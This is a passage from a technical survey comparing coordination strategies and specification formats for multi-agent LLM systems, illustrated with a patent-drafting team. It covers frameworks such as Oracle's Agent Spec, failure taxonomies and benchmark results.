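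Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text alone. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either by making a second call that only reformatted the answer or by letting the model think before writing it.

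On this basis, the schema for the Evidence Summary in the patent example could be improved, without any drawback, by putting the reason before the verdict. Its fields are currently the medical use, the trials, the verdict and the reason, in that order, so a model that fills them in without thinking first has to commit to "true" or "false" and then justify it. The clinical scientist could also write the whole assessment in prose and use a second call to convert it into fields. But that call would be another handover, and it could lose an exception stated in the prose if the field accepts only "true" or "false".

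## How the frameworks compare, and attempts at a common specification

The table below compares the five frameworks on the six elements. "Explicit" means a framework has a component, a named field or a fixed procedure for an element. "Implicit" means the element appears only in the wording of prompts and messages. The CrewAI column describes the current version, and the other columns describe the designs in the original papers.

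| | MetaGPT | CrewAI | AutoGen | CAMEL | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Explicit: one fixed procedure | Explicit: ordered list of tasks | Absent: reply rules set the order | Implicit: the user agent plans as it goes | Implicit: the group's decision in each round |
| Tasks | Explicit: the project manager's list | Explicit: Task objects | Implicit: the opening message | Implicit: one passage of text | Implicit: parts of the decision |
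| Key objects | Explicit: documents in set formats | Explicit: task outputs | Implicit: messages in the transcript | Implicit: messages in the conversation | Implicit: the state of the work |
| Agents | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Actions | Explicit: named steps | Implicit: the agent's own steps within a task | Explicit: replies | Explicit: alternating turns | Implicit: parts of the decision |
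| Instructions | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

All five frameworks define agents and instructions explicitly, because a program can't call a model without text to send. The frameworks differ most on plans, tasks and key objects, because a model can often infer these from the conversation. Only MetaGPT and CrewAI define all three explicitly.

CAMEL's Workforce and AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, have since made tasks and the order of work more explicit.

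### What the six elements leave out

A strategy that fills in all six elements still isn't a working program. The patent plan leaves at least five matters open, which each framework settles in its own way:

| Matter | Question in the patent example | How one framework handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may reject a claim? | In CrewAI's hierarchical process, the manager judges the work |
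| Tools | Can the chemist search a compound database? | CrewAI attaches tools to an agent or a task |
| Memory | Do the agents remember objections from an earlier application? | AutoGen agents keep the messages of the current conversation |
| Termination | When do the revisions stop? | AutoGen stops at a chosen word, a function call or a limit |
| Failure handling | What happens if the patent database is unavailable? | CAMEL's Workforce retries, replans or splits the subtask |

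Authority also includes limits on what agents may spend or do. In *MAS-Lab*, a Cisco project, Augé, Grassi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers usually embed budgets and access rules in code or set them elsewhere, where nobody can check or compare them. Their format keeps these rules in a separate file that a developer applies on top of the description of the agents. The rules can cap the number of tool calls or restrict which agents may delegate to which others, and the software blocks any tool call or delegation that the files don't declare. The patent team could therefore use the same agents in testing and in real work, with a rule that disables the tool for filing applications during testing.

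### Open Agent Specification

Oracle released Open Agent Specification, or Agent Spec, in late 2025 so that developers could define an agent once and run it in different frameworks. Oracle's *Introducing Open Agent Specification* compares it to ONNX, a common format for moving trained neural networks between software libraries.

A developer writes the definition in JSON, YAML or a similar format. It describes components but contains no executable code. According to Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.0)*, every component has an identifier, a type and a name, and other components can refer to it by its identifier. The main kinds are:

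- An agent has a system prompt, a model, tools and a setting for human oversight.
- A tool has a name, a description, inputs and outputs. Its code is elsewhere, for example on the developer's computer or behind a web address.
- A flow is a graph of steps, which can include branches and loops.
- A node is one step in a flow. Version 26.1.0 has 13 types, including nodes that call a model, run an agent, use a tool, choose a branch or wait for a person's input.

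Two more components describe teams. In a ManagerWorkers component, a manager assigns tasks to workers, who can't talk to the user directly. A Swarm component lists which agents may call which others. Each permission runs one way, so the chemist could be allowed to call the clinical scientist without the clinical scientist being allowed to call the chemist. Agent Spec therefore covers some of the authority that the six elements leave out.

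Every input and output has a name and a type, such as text, number or list. A developer can connect an output to an input only if their types are compatible, so text can't go into a numeric input. But any type can be converted to text, and LLM agents mostly exchange text, so the check will miss many mistakes. For example, if the Novelty Memo and the Evidence Summary are both text, a developer could connect the memo to the summary's input by mistake and the types would still match.

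Within a flow, control edges determine which node runs next, and data edges determine which outputs become which inputs. Only one control edge can leave each branch of a node, so parallel work requires a special node that runs several flows side by side. Oracle advises against running agents inside that node because interruptions and user input can make the results unpredictable. Tasks 1 and 2 of the patent plan could in principle run at the same time, but a cautious developer would run them in sequence.

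Software can check a definition before any agent starts and reject it if, for example, two components share an identifier, an agent has no model or a flow has no start node. It can also compare a component's declared inputs with those it needs. If a prompt contains a placeholder for the Lab Notebook but the node doesn't list the notebook as an input, the definition is invalid.

A framework can read Agent Spec directly, as Oracle's WayFlow does, or use an adapter that translates the definition into the framework's objects. Oracle's *Changelog* lists adapters for AutoGen, CrewAI, LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework. Of the five frameworks in the comparison, only AutoGen and CrewAI are on this list.

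### Data edges and matching names

Some frameworks don't require data edges. In these frameworks, all nodes share one set of variables, and a node with an input called "claims" reads the value last stored under that name. Agent Spec also allows this. Sharing variables saves the developer some work, but data edges can express more.

Let (*u*, *x*, *v*, *y*) stand for a data edge that takes output *x* of node *u* to input *y* of node *v*. Matching by name is equivalent to drawing every edge in this set:

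*D*_name = {(*u*, *x*, *v*, *y*) : *x* = *y*}

A developer who draws the data edges can choose any set of edges whose types are compatible, including edges where *x* and *y* differ. *D*_name is one such set, so data edges can reproduce name matching, but name matching can't reproduce most other sets because it connects all equal names and no others.

Suppose the chemist and the clinical scientist both review the draft claims, and each has an output called "report". With name matching, the clinical scientist's report overwrites the chemist's, so the patent agent receives only one set of objections. With data edges, the chemist's report can go to an input called "lab objections" and the clinical scientist's to one called "trial objections". The developer could instead give each agent's output a different name, but this doesn't help when the same agent works at several points in a flow, because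 its output names are the same at each point.

If several data edges lead to the same input, Agent Spec uses the output of the node that ran last, so a developer can have one value replace another. This suits the late discovery in the patent example, because a second novelty check would replace the old memo with a new one. If the developer places task 2 before task 1, a branch from task 4 back to task 1 would also leave the Evidence Summary unchanged.

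A flow also has a conversation, and every agent in the flow can read all its messages, even those from agents it shares no data edge with. The clinical scientist could therefore see the chemist's objections before writing an independent review. Oracle warns developers not to rely on separate agents for isolation.

### Two patent tasks in Agent Spec

Tasks 2 and 3 of the patent plan could take this form in Agent Spec:

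| Node | Agent | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess medical use (task 2) | Clinical scientist | Trial Results | report |
| Draft claims (task 3) | Patent agent | Novelty Memo, Evidence Summary | claims |
| Check lab support (task 3) | Chemist | Draft claims, Lab Notebook | report |
| Check medical uses (task 3) | Clinical scientist | Draft claims, Evidence Summary | report |
| Revise claims (task 3) | Patent agent | Draft claims, lab objections, trial objections | claims |

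Control edges connect the nodes from top to bottom. Two data edges carry the report from "Assess medical use", one to the Evidence Summary input of "Draft claims" and the other to "Check medical uses". The fifth action of task 3, which delivers the claims, becomes the end node of the flow.

The clinical scientist has two different tasks. Agent Spec handles this with a "specialized agent", which adds instructions, inputs and tools to a basic definition but keeps the same outputs. Task 2 should produce a list with four typed fields for each medical use, a format that doesn't suit a review of the claims. The developer must either define two clinical scientists or define one that always returns plain text. In CrewAI, the output format belongs to the task, so the same agent can use a different schema for each task.

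In this translation, the flow serves as the plan, a node roughly corresponds to an action, and the prompts contain the instructions. Tasks and key objects have no components of their own. A developer can group the nodes of task 3 into a smaller flow that runs as a single node, but that node has no field for an acceptance test. The Evidence Summary becomes a typed value without a version number or a record of what it replaced.

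Some details can be kept only as text. There is no field for AgentCoord's interaction types, such as "critique", so the developer would have to put them in a node's name or description. An agent's role and goal become part of its system prompt. The rule for merging the two reviews is still free text.

Agent Spec also lacks some of the things missing from the six elements. In version 26.1.0, Oracle listed memory and planning as topics for later versions. Version 26.1.2 added data storage, summaries of long conversations, rules for retrying remote calls and a node that catches errors.

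### One definition on four runtimes

*Open Agent Specification* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2026) uses its format to compare four runtimes, the programs that carry out a definition: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and WayFlow. Each runtime ran the same definitions on three benchmarks. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions, which the agents could answer using web search. BIRD-SQL has 1,534 questions that an agent must turn into database queries. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer.

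The table shows the Oracle team's first published scores for a single agent with tools, with the average time per question or customer request in brackets:

| Runtime | Factual questions, GPT-4.1 mini | Factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B | Database queries, GPT-4.1 | Retail service, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WayFlow | 79.0 (6.2 s) | 79.2 (4.6 s) | 54.1 (7.2 s) | 64.7 (43.0 s) |
| LangGraph | 75.5 (4.6 s) | 77.6 (4.1 s) | 53.7 (5.7 s) | 71.5 (37.5 s) |
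| AutoGen | 67.9 (4.6 s) | 54.9 (3.4 s) | 54.1 (6.1 s) | 73.5 (55.5 s) |
| CrewAI | 81.1 (7.2 s) | 82.3 (8.1 s) | 54.3 (12.2 s) | 62.5 (62.7 s) |

The definition ran on all four runtimes, but their scores differed by up to 27 points. CrewAI scored highest on factual questions and lowest on retail service, while AutoGen did the reverse. When the retail agent had to succeed in all four attempts, AutoGen's lead over CrewAI grew from 11 points to 14. On database queries, the four runtimes scored within a point of one another, though CrewAI took about twice as long as LangGraph.

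Oracle's researchers attribute much of the variation to text the frameworks add. Each framework wraps the system prompt in its own instructions and has its own way of prompting the model to use tools. AutoGen did especially badly with Llama on factual questions because it supports only models with built-in tool calling. CrewAI needs a task as well as an agent, so the adapter has to add instructions. A common definition therefore determines only part of the model's input.

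The format also deliberately leaves some behavior up to each runtime, including how it enforces structured output, how it pauses for a person's approval and how it handles two tools with the same name.

Frameworks can differ much more in other tests. Rasheed and colleagues ran AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph on the same three reasoning benchmarks. All three scored about 90% on ARC, which consists of science questions. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, CrewAI scored 42.8%, LangGraph 44.4% and AutoGen 4.6%. Since the three scored about the same on ARC, the large gap on GSM8K probably comes from how the framework handled the prompts or answers.

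The Oracle team also tested fixed flows. For factual questions, the flow tried a simple search first, then broke harder questions into parts and checked its own answer. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 88.1 on WayFlow and 85.3 on LangGraph, well above the single agents, but took about 23 seconds per question. For database queries, a flow that planned, wrote and reviewed each query scored 55.5 on WayFlow and 55.9 on LangGraph, compared with 54.4 for a single call to GPT-4.1. AutoGen and CrewAI have no scores because they couldn't run flows of this kind, so the best-performing definitions were also the least portable.

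The team initially emphasized that the definitions behaved consistently across frameworks. The 2026 conference abstract instead states that the runtimes "differ meaningfully in accuracy, latency, and execution behavior", which describes the figures better. The figures are good evidence that a single agent's definition can move between frameworks, but a developer would have to retest it after each move. The experiments didn't include a team of agents, so they provide no evidence about moving a coordination strategy like the patent plan.

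The conference paper's 20 authors all work at Oracle, which sells agent software and has built Agent Spec into several of its products. Oracle also makes WayFlow, one of the four runtimes. WayFlow didn't come first in every comparison, so the results don't look like simple promotion. But Oracle also supplied the adapters, so a low score for another framework could reflect a poor translation by its adapter.

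### Other declarative formats

Agent Spec is a declarative format, meaning that a developer describes the workflow as data and other software executes it. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) lists such formats alongside prompts, ordinary code and older business languages such as BPEL, which formally describe tasks and transitions.

On 23 July 2026, Microsoft released version 1.0 of its declarative workflows for Python, after a stable release for .NET. Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026) gives the example of a support desk, where a triage agent classifies each request and stores the category in a variable. A condition then compares the category with "Billing" and "Sales" to choose the next agent. A manager can read the routing rules without knowing the framework's code, and a developer can change them by editing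 the workflow file.

The file refers to the agents only by name, and Microsoft's cloud service stores their definitions. According to Microsoft's *agent-framework-declarative 1.5.1*, declarative workflows, which express the plan, are stable, but the companion format for defining agents is still experimental. Agent Spec, by contrast, included both agents and flows from the start.

Microsoft's framework handles data with named variables, but each step can specify where to store its result. Two calls to the clinical scientist could save their reports under different names, which avoids the overwriting problem without separate data edges. A later step can still overwrite either variable by mistake.

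The format is for Microsoft's own framework, so it doesn't make a workflow portable to CrewAI or LangGraph. Microsoft's April documentation, *Declarative Workflows*, recommends the format for standard patterns and for workflows that change often, and code for complex logic. It also describes slightly different file structures for C# and Python.

*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a system at PayPal. Developers build a pipeline from steps such as "for each item" or "run this part if a condition holds". The system turns the pipeline into JSON, which programs in Java, Python or Go can execute. It distinguishes tools, which the model chooses to call, from functions, which the pipeline always calls at a set point.

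Daunis compared the system with a conventional program on 1,000 customer sessions, using the same model and tools:

| Measure | Conventional code | Declarative pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | 48 hours | 16 hours |
| Time to add a tool or change the workflow | 8.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Lines of code | 850 | 220 |
| Successful sessions | 78% | 89% |
| Average steps | 9.2 | 6.4 |

The fall in development time is 67%, although the abstract gives 60%. Either would be a large saving, but the result is weak evidence about declarative formats in general. Daunis calls the evaluation preliminary, and it covers one company's shopping assistant. The paper doesn't report how many developers built each version, or whether experience with the first version helped with the second. The higher success rate may come from a better workflow, which a developer could also have written in ordinary code.

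Daunis acknowledges the language's drawbacks. It deliberately excludes some operations, such as unlimited recursion, so developers sometimes need workarounds. They can add custom functions, but that moves part of the behavior back into code. Errors are also harder to trace through nested pipelines.

### Specifications and protocols

A declarative format describes how a system should work. A protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A) covers what passes between programs while the system runs. Augé and colleagues also discuss the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF), a format for describing agents so that others can find them. The patent team could use all of these together:

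| Standard | What it covers | Use in the patent example |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | The chemist searches a compound database |
| A2A | Messages and task states between agents on different systems | The team sends the novelty check to a search company |
| OASF | Descriptions of agents and their capabilities | The team looks for an agent that can search patents |
| Agent Spec | Agents, tools and workflows | A file defines the team and the order of its work |

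MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, saves the developer from writing a separate connection for every database and framework. The server that runs the compound database lists its tools and their inputs, and any compatible agent can call them. But MCP doesn't specify when the chemist agent should search or which agent should read the result.

Agent Spec has one component for a remote agent that communicates through A2A and another that collects the tools from an MCP server. A developer can define a database tool with the exact inputs it should accept. If the database company later changes those inputs, the definition becomes invalid, and the runtime can report an error before the agent tries to use the tool.

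A team can still coordinate badly when all these standards work correctly. The chemist could receive a valid search result through MCP, and the search company could return a completed task through A2A, but the team might have no rule for what to do if their findings conflict. That rule belongs in the workflow or an instruction.

### The case against early standardization

Agent Spec is only partly comparable to ONNX, because an Agent Spec file determines behavior less closely. An ONNX file describes mathematical operations, which different programs can carry out with nearly the same results. An Agent Spec file contains English prompts, whose effect depends on the model and on any text the framework adds. Developers may therefore wrongly expect an agent to behave the same way in every framework that loads the same file.

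Designing a common format also means choosing which features to include. If it includes only what every framework supports, developers lose the features that led them to choose a particular framework. If it includes more, some frameworks can't run everything written in it, as with the flows that AutoGen and CrewAI couldn't execute. Agent Spec allows plug-ins and tools specific to one runtime, but Oracle acknowledges that such tools can limit portability.

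The formats are still changing. Under Oracle's rules, a small update, marked by the last part of the version number, must not add features. Yet Oracle added several in version 26.1.2, including the error-catching node and data storage, and made changes that can break existing files. Developers had evidently found gaps that needed filling quickly. Extending the format this fast would have been harder if many companies already depended on it.

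Early agreement could also make the wrong ideas standard. Augé and colleagues object that current formats describe mostly static structure and leave behavior underspecified. For example, a file can list the chemist and the patent agent without stating that a claim can't go into the application while the chemist still objects. A shared language also doesn't guarantee that systems can work together, as KQML shows.

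It is also unclear which format will last. dbInsight's *Oracle AI Database 26ai* (2026), an analyst's note that Oracle hosts on its website, says it is "too early to pick a winner" because Microsoft and OpenAI offer alternatives. A team that converts its system now may have to convert it again.

But waiting can make it harder to switch frameworks later. An AutoGen team that had written its agents in Agent Spec could try the Microsoft Agent Framework adapter before rewriting anything, while other AutoGen users have to rewrite their agents first. The patent team could reasonably compromise by keeping prompts, tool descriptions and typed inputs in a common format, since most frameworks need them in some form, and leaving the loops and recovery rules in the framework's own code. It could test any new runtime on patent applications whose correct claims the team already knows.

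## Whether shared structure reduces ambiguity and improves results

A shared structure for coordination strategies could help people understand what a team of agents is going to do, prevent coordination failures, or improve the final result. None of these guarantees the others. In the patent example, the user might fully understand the plan and the agents might pass on every document as planned, yet the application could still fail because the chemist misread the Lab Notebook.

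### Whether people understand the strategy

Pan and colleagues tested AgentCoord with 12 people aged 23 to 28 from a local university. All of them had used ChatGPT, but only four had first-hand experience of a multi-agent system. Each participant tried three systems, in an order that varied from person to person:

- AgentCoord, with its six elements and graphical interface
- AutoAgents, which writes a list of steps and names the agents for each, shown in a simple text editor
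- AutoGen's group chat, where a planner agent drafts a strategy in free prose and the user refines it by chatting

With each system, participants chose a goal, such as writing a children's tutorial on a sorting algorithm. They improved at least three aspects of the strategy, ran it, and then improved it again based on the result.

Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that AgentCoord's structure was expressive and easy to understand and that it helped them design a strategy. Both statements averaged 4.75, with nine people choosing 5 and three choosing 4. AgentCoord also scored higher than the other two systems for understanding strategies, exploring alternatives, analyzing results and satisfaction with the final result.

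The three systems tended to fail in different ways. With AutoGen's free-form strategies, the agents often strayed from what the user expected and sometimes entered an endless loop. AutoAgents had no such loops, but its results usually lacked something important that the strategy called for. In one story, the main characters from the design stage never appeared. AgentCoord's results had similar gaps, but participants could usually trace the cause and correct that part of the strategy.

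The study can't separate the effect of the six elements from that of the interface. AgentCoord draws the plan as a graph, highlights text in color and links each result to the inputs that influenced it, while the other systems print their results in a text terminal. A participant looking for the missing characters could click on the story and follow the lines backwards. The same six elements in a plain text file might have helped much less. The questionnaire had separate items for the structure and the visual organization, but participants had only seen the two together.

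Comparing AutoAgents with AutoGen is more useful for judging the effect of structure, because both used plain text. Numbered steps seem to have been enough to stop the loops, though the two programs also differ in their prompts and in how they carry out a strategy.

The ratings are all opinions, and nobody checked whether participants could predict which agent would write the final draft or what it would receive. A stricter test would show one group a strategy as prose and another group the same strategy as named fields, both in the same plain layout, and ask both groups such questions. Until someone runs that test, the study is decent evidence that people find the structure clear, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand strategies better.

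### Fourteen ways to fail

The best-known evidence on coordination failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs, and grouped the problems they found into 14 failure modes. Annotators who labeled traces independently agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The researchers then used a model to label more traces. The paper's latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and MetaGPT.

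Published figures from this work differ because the shares changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the older shares: 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for verification. The latest version gives about 44%, 32% and 24%, and renames the largest category system design issues. The new name fits better because the category includes repeated steps and lost conversation history, which can happen even when the specification is clear.

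Later papers sometimes overstate the results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination, the sum of the two largest categories in the older version. It also says that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%, but those rates were measured on benchmarks.

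The table gives the shares from the latest version. The last column is an assessment of what a structured strategy could do about each failure, and is not part of the taxonomy.

| Failure mode | Share | What structure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Little, if the requirement was already clear |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Restrict what each role can do |
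| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Fix the order and limit repeats |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Store results outside the conversation |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% | Set a stopping rule that software applies |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Keep a record of finished steps |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Settle some questions in advance |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Give each agent a narrower task |
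| Withholding information | 0.85% | Require a field for it |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Deliver the input, but not make the agent use it |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Little |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Require a complete output |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Require a check |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Replace the agent's judgment with a program, where possible |

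Only one of these modes, failing to ask for clarification, involves ambiguity by definition, because the agent has met unclear or incomplete information and guessed. It accounts for 6.8% of the failures. Agents may also miss when to stop because nobody stated it clearly, and counting those failures would raise the share to 19.2%. Counting every violated specification as an unclear one would raise it to 32.5%, but that is too high.

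In one example, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, and it wrote a program with a short, fixed list of words. They then removed the ambiguity by stating explicitly that the game should not have a fixed word bank, but ChatDev used a fixed list again.

Structure may therefore prevent more failures by controlling the order of work and requiring checks than by making language more precise. A fixed sequence largely rules out the most common failure mode, repeated steps, which is consistent with the absence of loops in AutoAgents. A program can also require a check that an agent would have skipped, though it can't ensure that the check is good. In another of Cemri and colleagues' examples, ChatDev's agents approved a chess program with runtime errors after superficial checks.

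*Maat* (2026) describes software that enforces contracts between agents, and matches some of the failure modes with automatic checks. The software requires certain fields in a handover to catch withheld information, and compares names and other details across successive handovers to catch ignored input. The mapping is conceptual and doesn't measure how many failures the checks prevent.

Required fields also depend on the designer anticipating what the next agent will need. In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, a phone agent had the username format a service expected but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the login kept failing. A required field for the username format would have prevented this, but the designer would have had to foresee the problem to include one.

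Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its model. On one set of programming tasks, clearer role specifications raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a step to verify the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. Neither change made ChatDev reliable, but these results are more direct evidence than the shares of failure labels, which don't show how many tasks would have succeeded without a given failure. They also suggest that a check against the overall goal can improve results more than clearer role descriptions.

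### Failures in discussion

A more recent taxonomy covers failures in debates, in which agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Models did most of the labeling, and their broad categories closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

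Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of these debates, and failures in reaching agreement in 83.4%. The share for recovery is less striking than it looks, because a team that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it. Pitre and colleagues' comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
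| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful teams made reasoning mistakes as often as unsuccessful ones, but corrected more of them. Discussion also tended to preserve the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Agents who were correct but outnumbered at the start failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

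Pitre and colleagues then compared teams that differed in only one respect. On questions that required combining several facts, giving agents a way to retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures, and neither did assigning explicit roles. A hierarchy reduced how often teams switched back and forth between answers, but did not reduce failures.

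This counts against roles as a general remedy, in line with the earlier evidence on personas. It is weaker evidence about the other elements, because the agents in these debates answered a single question and had no series of tasks to complete or documents to hand over. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized open-weight ones.

In the patent example, the agents might agree too early if the chemist objects to claim 1 but gives in when the patent agent and the clinical scientist are both satisfied with it. AgentCoord's fields would still show a critique followed by an improvement, as planned. An instruction requiring the patent agent to check each objection against the Lab Notebook would be more useful than the labels.

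A structured record can still help software detect problems in a team's discussion. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the agents' answers in each round, including how much the agents disagreed, how often they changed their minds and how confident they were. Without using the text of their messages, the model predicted whether a team was about to agree too early, and was right for 66% of debates, compared with 56% for a rule that never gives a warning. It did better at predicting when a team would fail to recover after answering "unknown", with 89% against 69%. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on these warnings improves the answers. The warnings require each agent to state its answer in a form that a program can compare from round to round, which free conversation doesn't guarantee.

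Different kinds of system also fail differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people or organizations and keep their own private information. Its taxonomy has no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations, because these failures can occur only when the agents share one process. It includes new problems instead. For example, a team may never discover that an outside agent has the ability it needs, or may choose an agent because of how its description is worded. If the patent team hired an outside search company, a clear internal plan would not protect it from these errors.

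### When the format causes the failure

Structure can also cause failures that free prose doesn't, because an agent may fill in the form incorrectly. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, analyzes AgentVerse's errors with Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model. AgentVerse's recruiter must write a set number of expert descriptions in a particular format. When the model got the format wrong, the system could fail to produce any final answer.

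Format errors made up about 22% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of difficult science questions, 53% on a broad test of knowledge and 57% on mathematics. Stronger models make fewer such errors, and constrained decoding can prevent most of them. But comparing frameworks with a weak model can be misleading, because a structured framework may look bad at mathematics when the model just can't write the list of experts in the required format.

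### MetaGPT against ChatDev

The early case for structured communication rested partly on a comparison between MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both simulate software companies. Hong and colleagues wrote 70 software tasks, such as small games and data displays, and compared the two systems on seven picked at random. They also ran MetaGPT without the loop in which the engineer tests and repairs the code.

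| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT without the test loop | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Corrections by a person | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Running time | 762 s | 503 s | 541 s |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

MetaGPT's programs ran much better than ChatDev's. The test loop explains little of the difference in executability, since MetaGPT still scored 3.67 without it. Roles alone can't explain the difference either, because ChatDev also assigns tasks by role and has agents review code.

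The two systems still differ in much more than message format. MetaGPT's agents write requirements, a technical design and interface definitions before any code, and ChatDev's agents write none of these. The prompts also differ, and even without the test loop MetaGPT used 28% more tokens. Its programs may have run better because the documents had fixed fields, because the agents planned the program before writing it, or because they did more work. Testing a version of MetaGPT whose agents wrote the same requirements and design in free prose would separate the first explanation from the other two.

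The correction figures also support the use of documents less strongly than the ratings do. Without the test loop, people had to correct MetaGPT's programs nearly as often as ChatDev's, so most of the reduction in corrections came from running the code.

Hong and colleagues present MetaGPT as more efficient because it used 124.3 tokens per line of code, about half of ChatDev's 248.9. This measure favors long programs. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens per task and wrote programs more than three times as long, which is an advantage only if the extra code is useful. The comparison used seven tasks and models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It supports MetaGPT's whole procedure over ChatDev's but doesn't isolate the effect of structured communication.

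### Coordination or information

A broader objection to many comparisons of this kind is that if one team has more tools, more documents or a longer transcript than another, its better results may come from what the agents know rather than how they work together. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) express this objection mathematically in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*.

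Let *H* be all the information available when someone has to choose a final action, and let *V*(*H*) be the lowest failure rate that any method could achieve with it:

*V*(*H*) = E[1 − max over *a* of *P*(*a* is correct | *H*)]

For each possible state of the information, the best method picks the action *a* that is most likely to be correct. *V*(*H*) is the average chance that even this action is wrong. A real system also makes avoidable mistakes, so its failure rate is

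*R* = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*),

where *e*(*H*) is the additional risk from using the information badly.

Suppose the patent agent must name the earlier patent that covers the compound, and the Novelty Memo narrows the choice to two equally likely candidates. *V*(*H*) is then 0.5. If the patent agent misreads the memo and is wrong 60% of the time, *e*(*H*) is 0.1. A reviewer who reads the same memo can catch the misreading and reduce the failure rate to 50%. As in Heng's tests with a hidden event, only new information, such as the text of one of the two patents, can reduce it further.

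The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concludes that without new information from outside, a team can't beat an ideal single decision maker who has everything the team has. This is because the chemist and the clinical scientist derive everything they report to the patent agent from the Lab Notebook and the Trial Results. A single agent with both documents could work out the same reports itself, and would also have the details the reports leave out.

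Real teams may still help, because real models are not ideal decision makers. A single agent may overlook a result in a long context that a specialist with a shorter context would find. In the formula, the team then has a smaller *e*(*H*), which may outweigh its larger *V*(*H*). Whether it does depends on the model and task, and an experiment can test this only if the competing systems start with the same information. Consistent with this account, Pitre and colleagues found that retrieval, which gives agents new information, helped far more than rearranging the team.

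### A test with the information held fixed

To meet this objection, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and all five arrangements had the same tools and basic prompt. The events were decided after the model's training data ended, and the researchers turned off web search, so the agents could see only each market's description and past prices.

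Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

| Arrangement | How the agents produce a forecast | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Three stages: research, analysis, forecast | 0.153 | 55,253 |
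| Independent ensemble | Three separate forecasts, which a program combines | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | Agents criticize each other and revise | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | Agents continue until they nearly agree or run out of rounds | 0.181 | 15,113 |

The differences are too small to be sure they are real. Because they were comparing ten pairs, the researchers set a significance threshold of *p* < 0.005, and the smallest *p*-value was 0.075. A less strict analysis suggested that consensus did worse than three of the others. The researchers estimate that about 500 questions would settle the comparisons with consensus and about 2,500 nearly all the rest. On the questions where both gave a forecast, the ensemble and the orchestrator differed by 0.0002, although the orchestrator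 cost about three times as much.

None of the arrangements beat the market price, which scored 0.152. The agents had no access to news and so had little to add to the price, which means this may be a poor test of what coordination can do. The experiment also didn't include a single agent answering each question once, so it can't show whether any of the five arrangements was better than no team.

The researchers controlled the information but not the amount of computation, and the pipeline used nearly four times as many tokens as consensus. They argue that this is part of the design, since agents that read each other's work need to process more text. That is reasonable for someone choosing a system, but even a significant advantage for the pipeline could have come from more computation rather than a better order of work.

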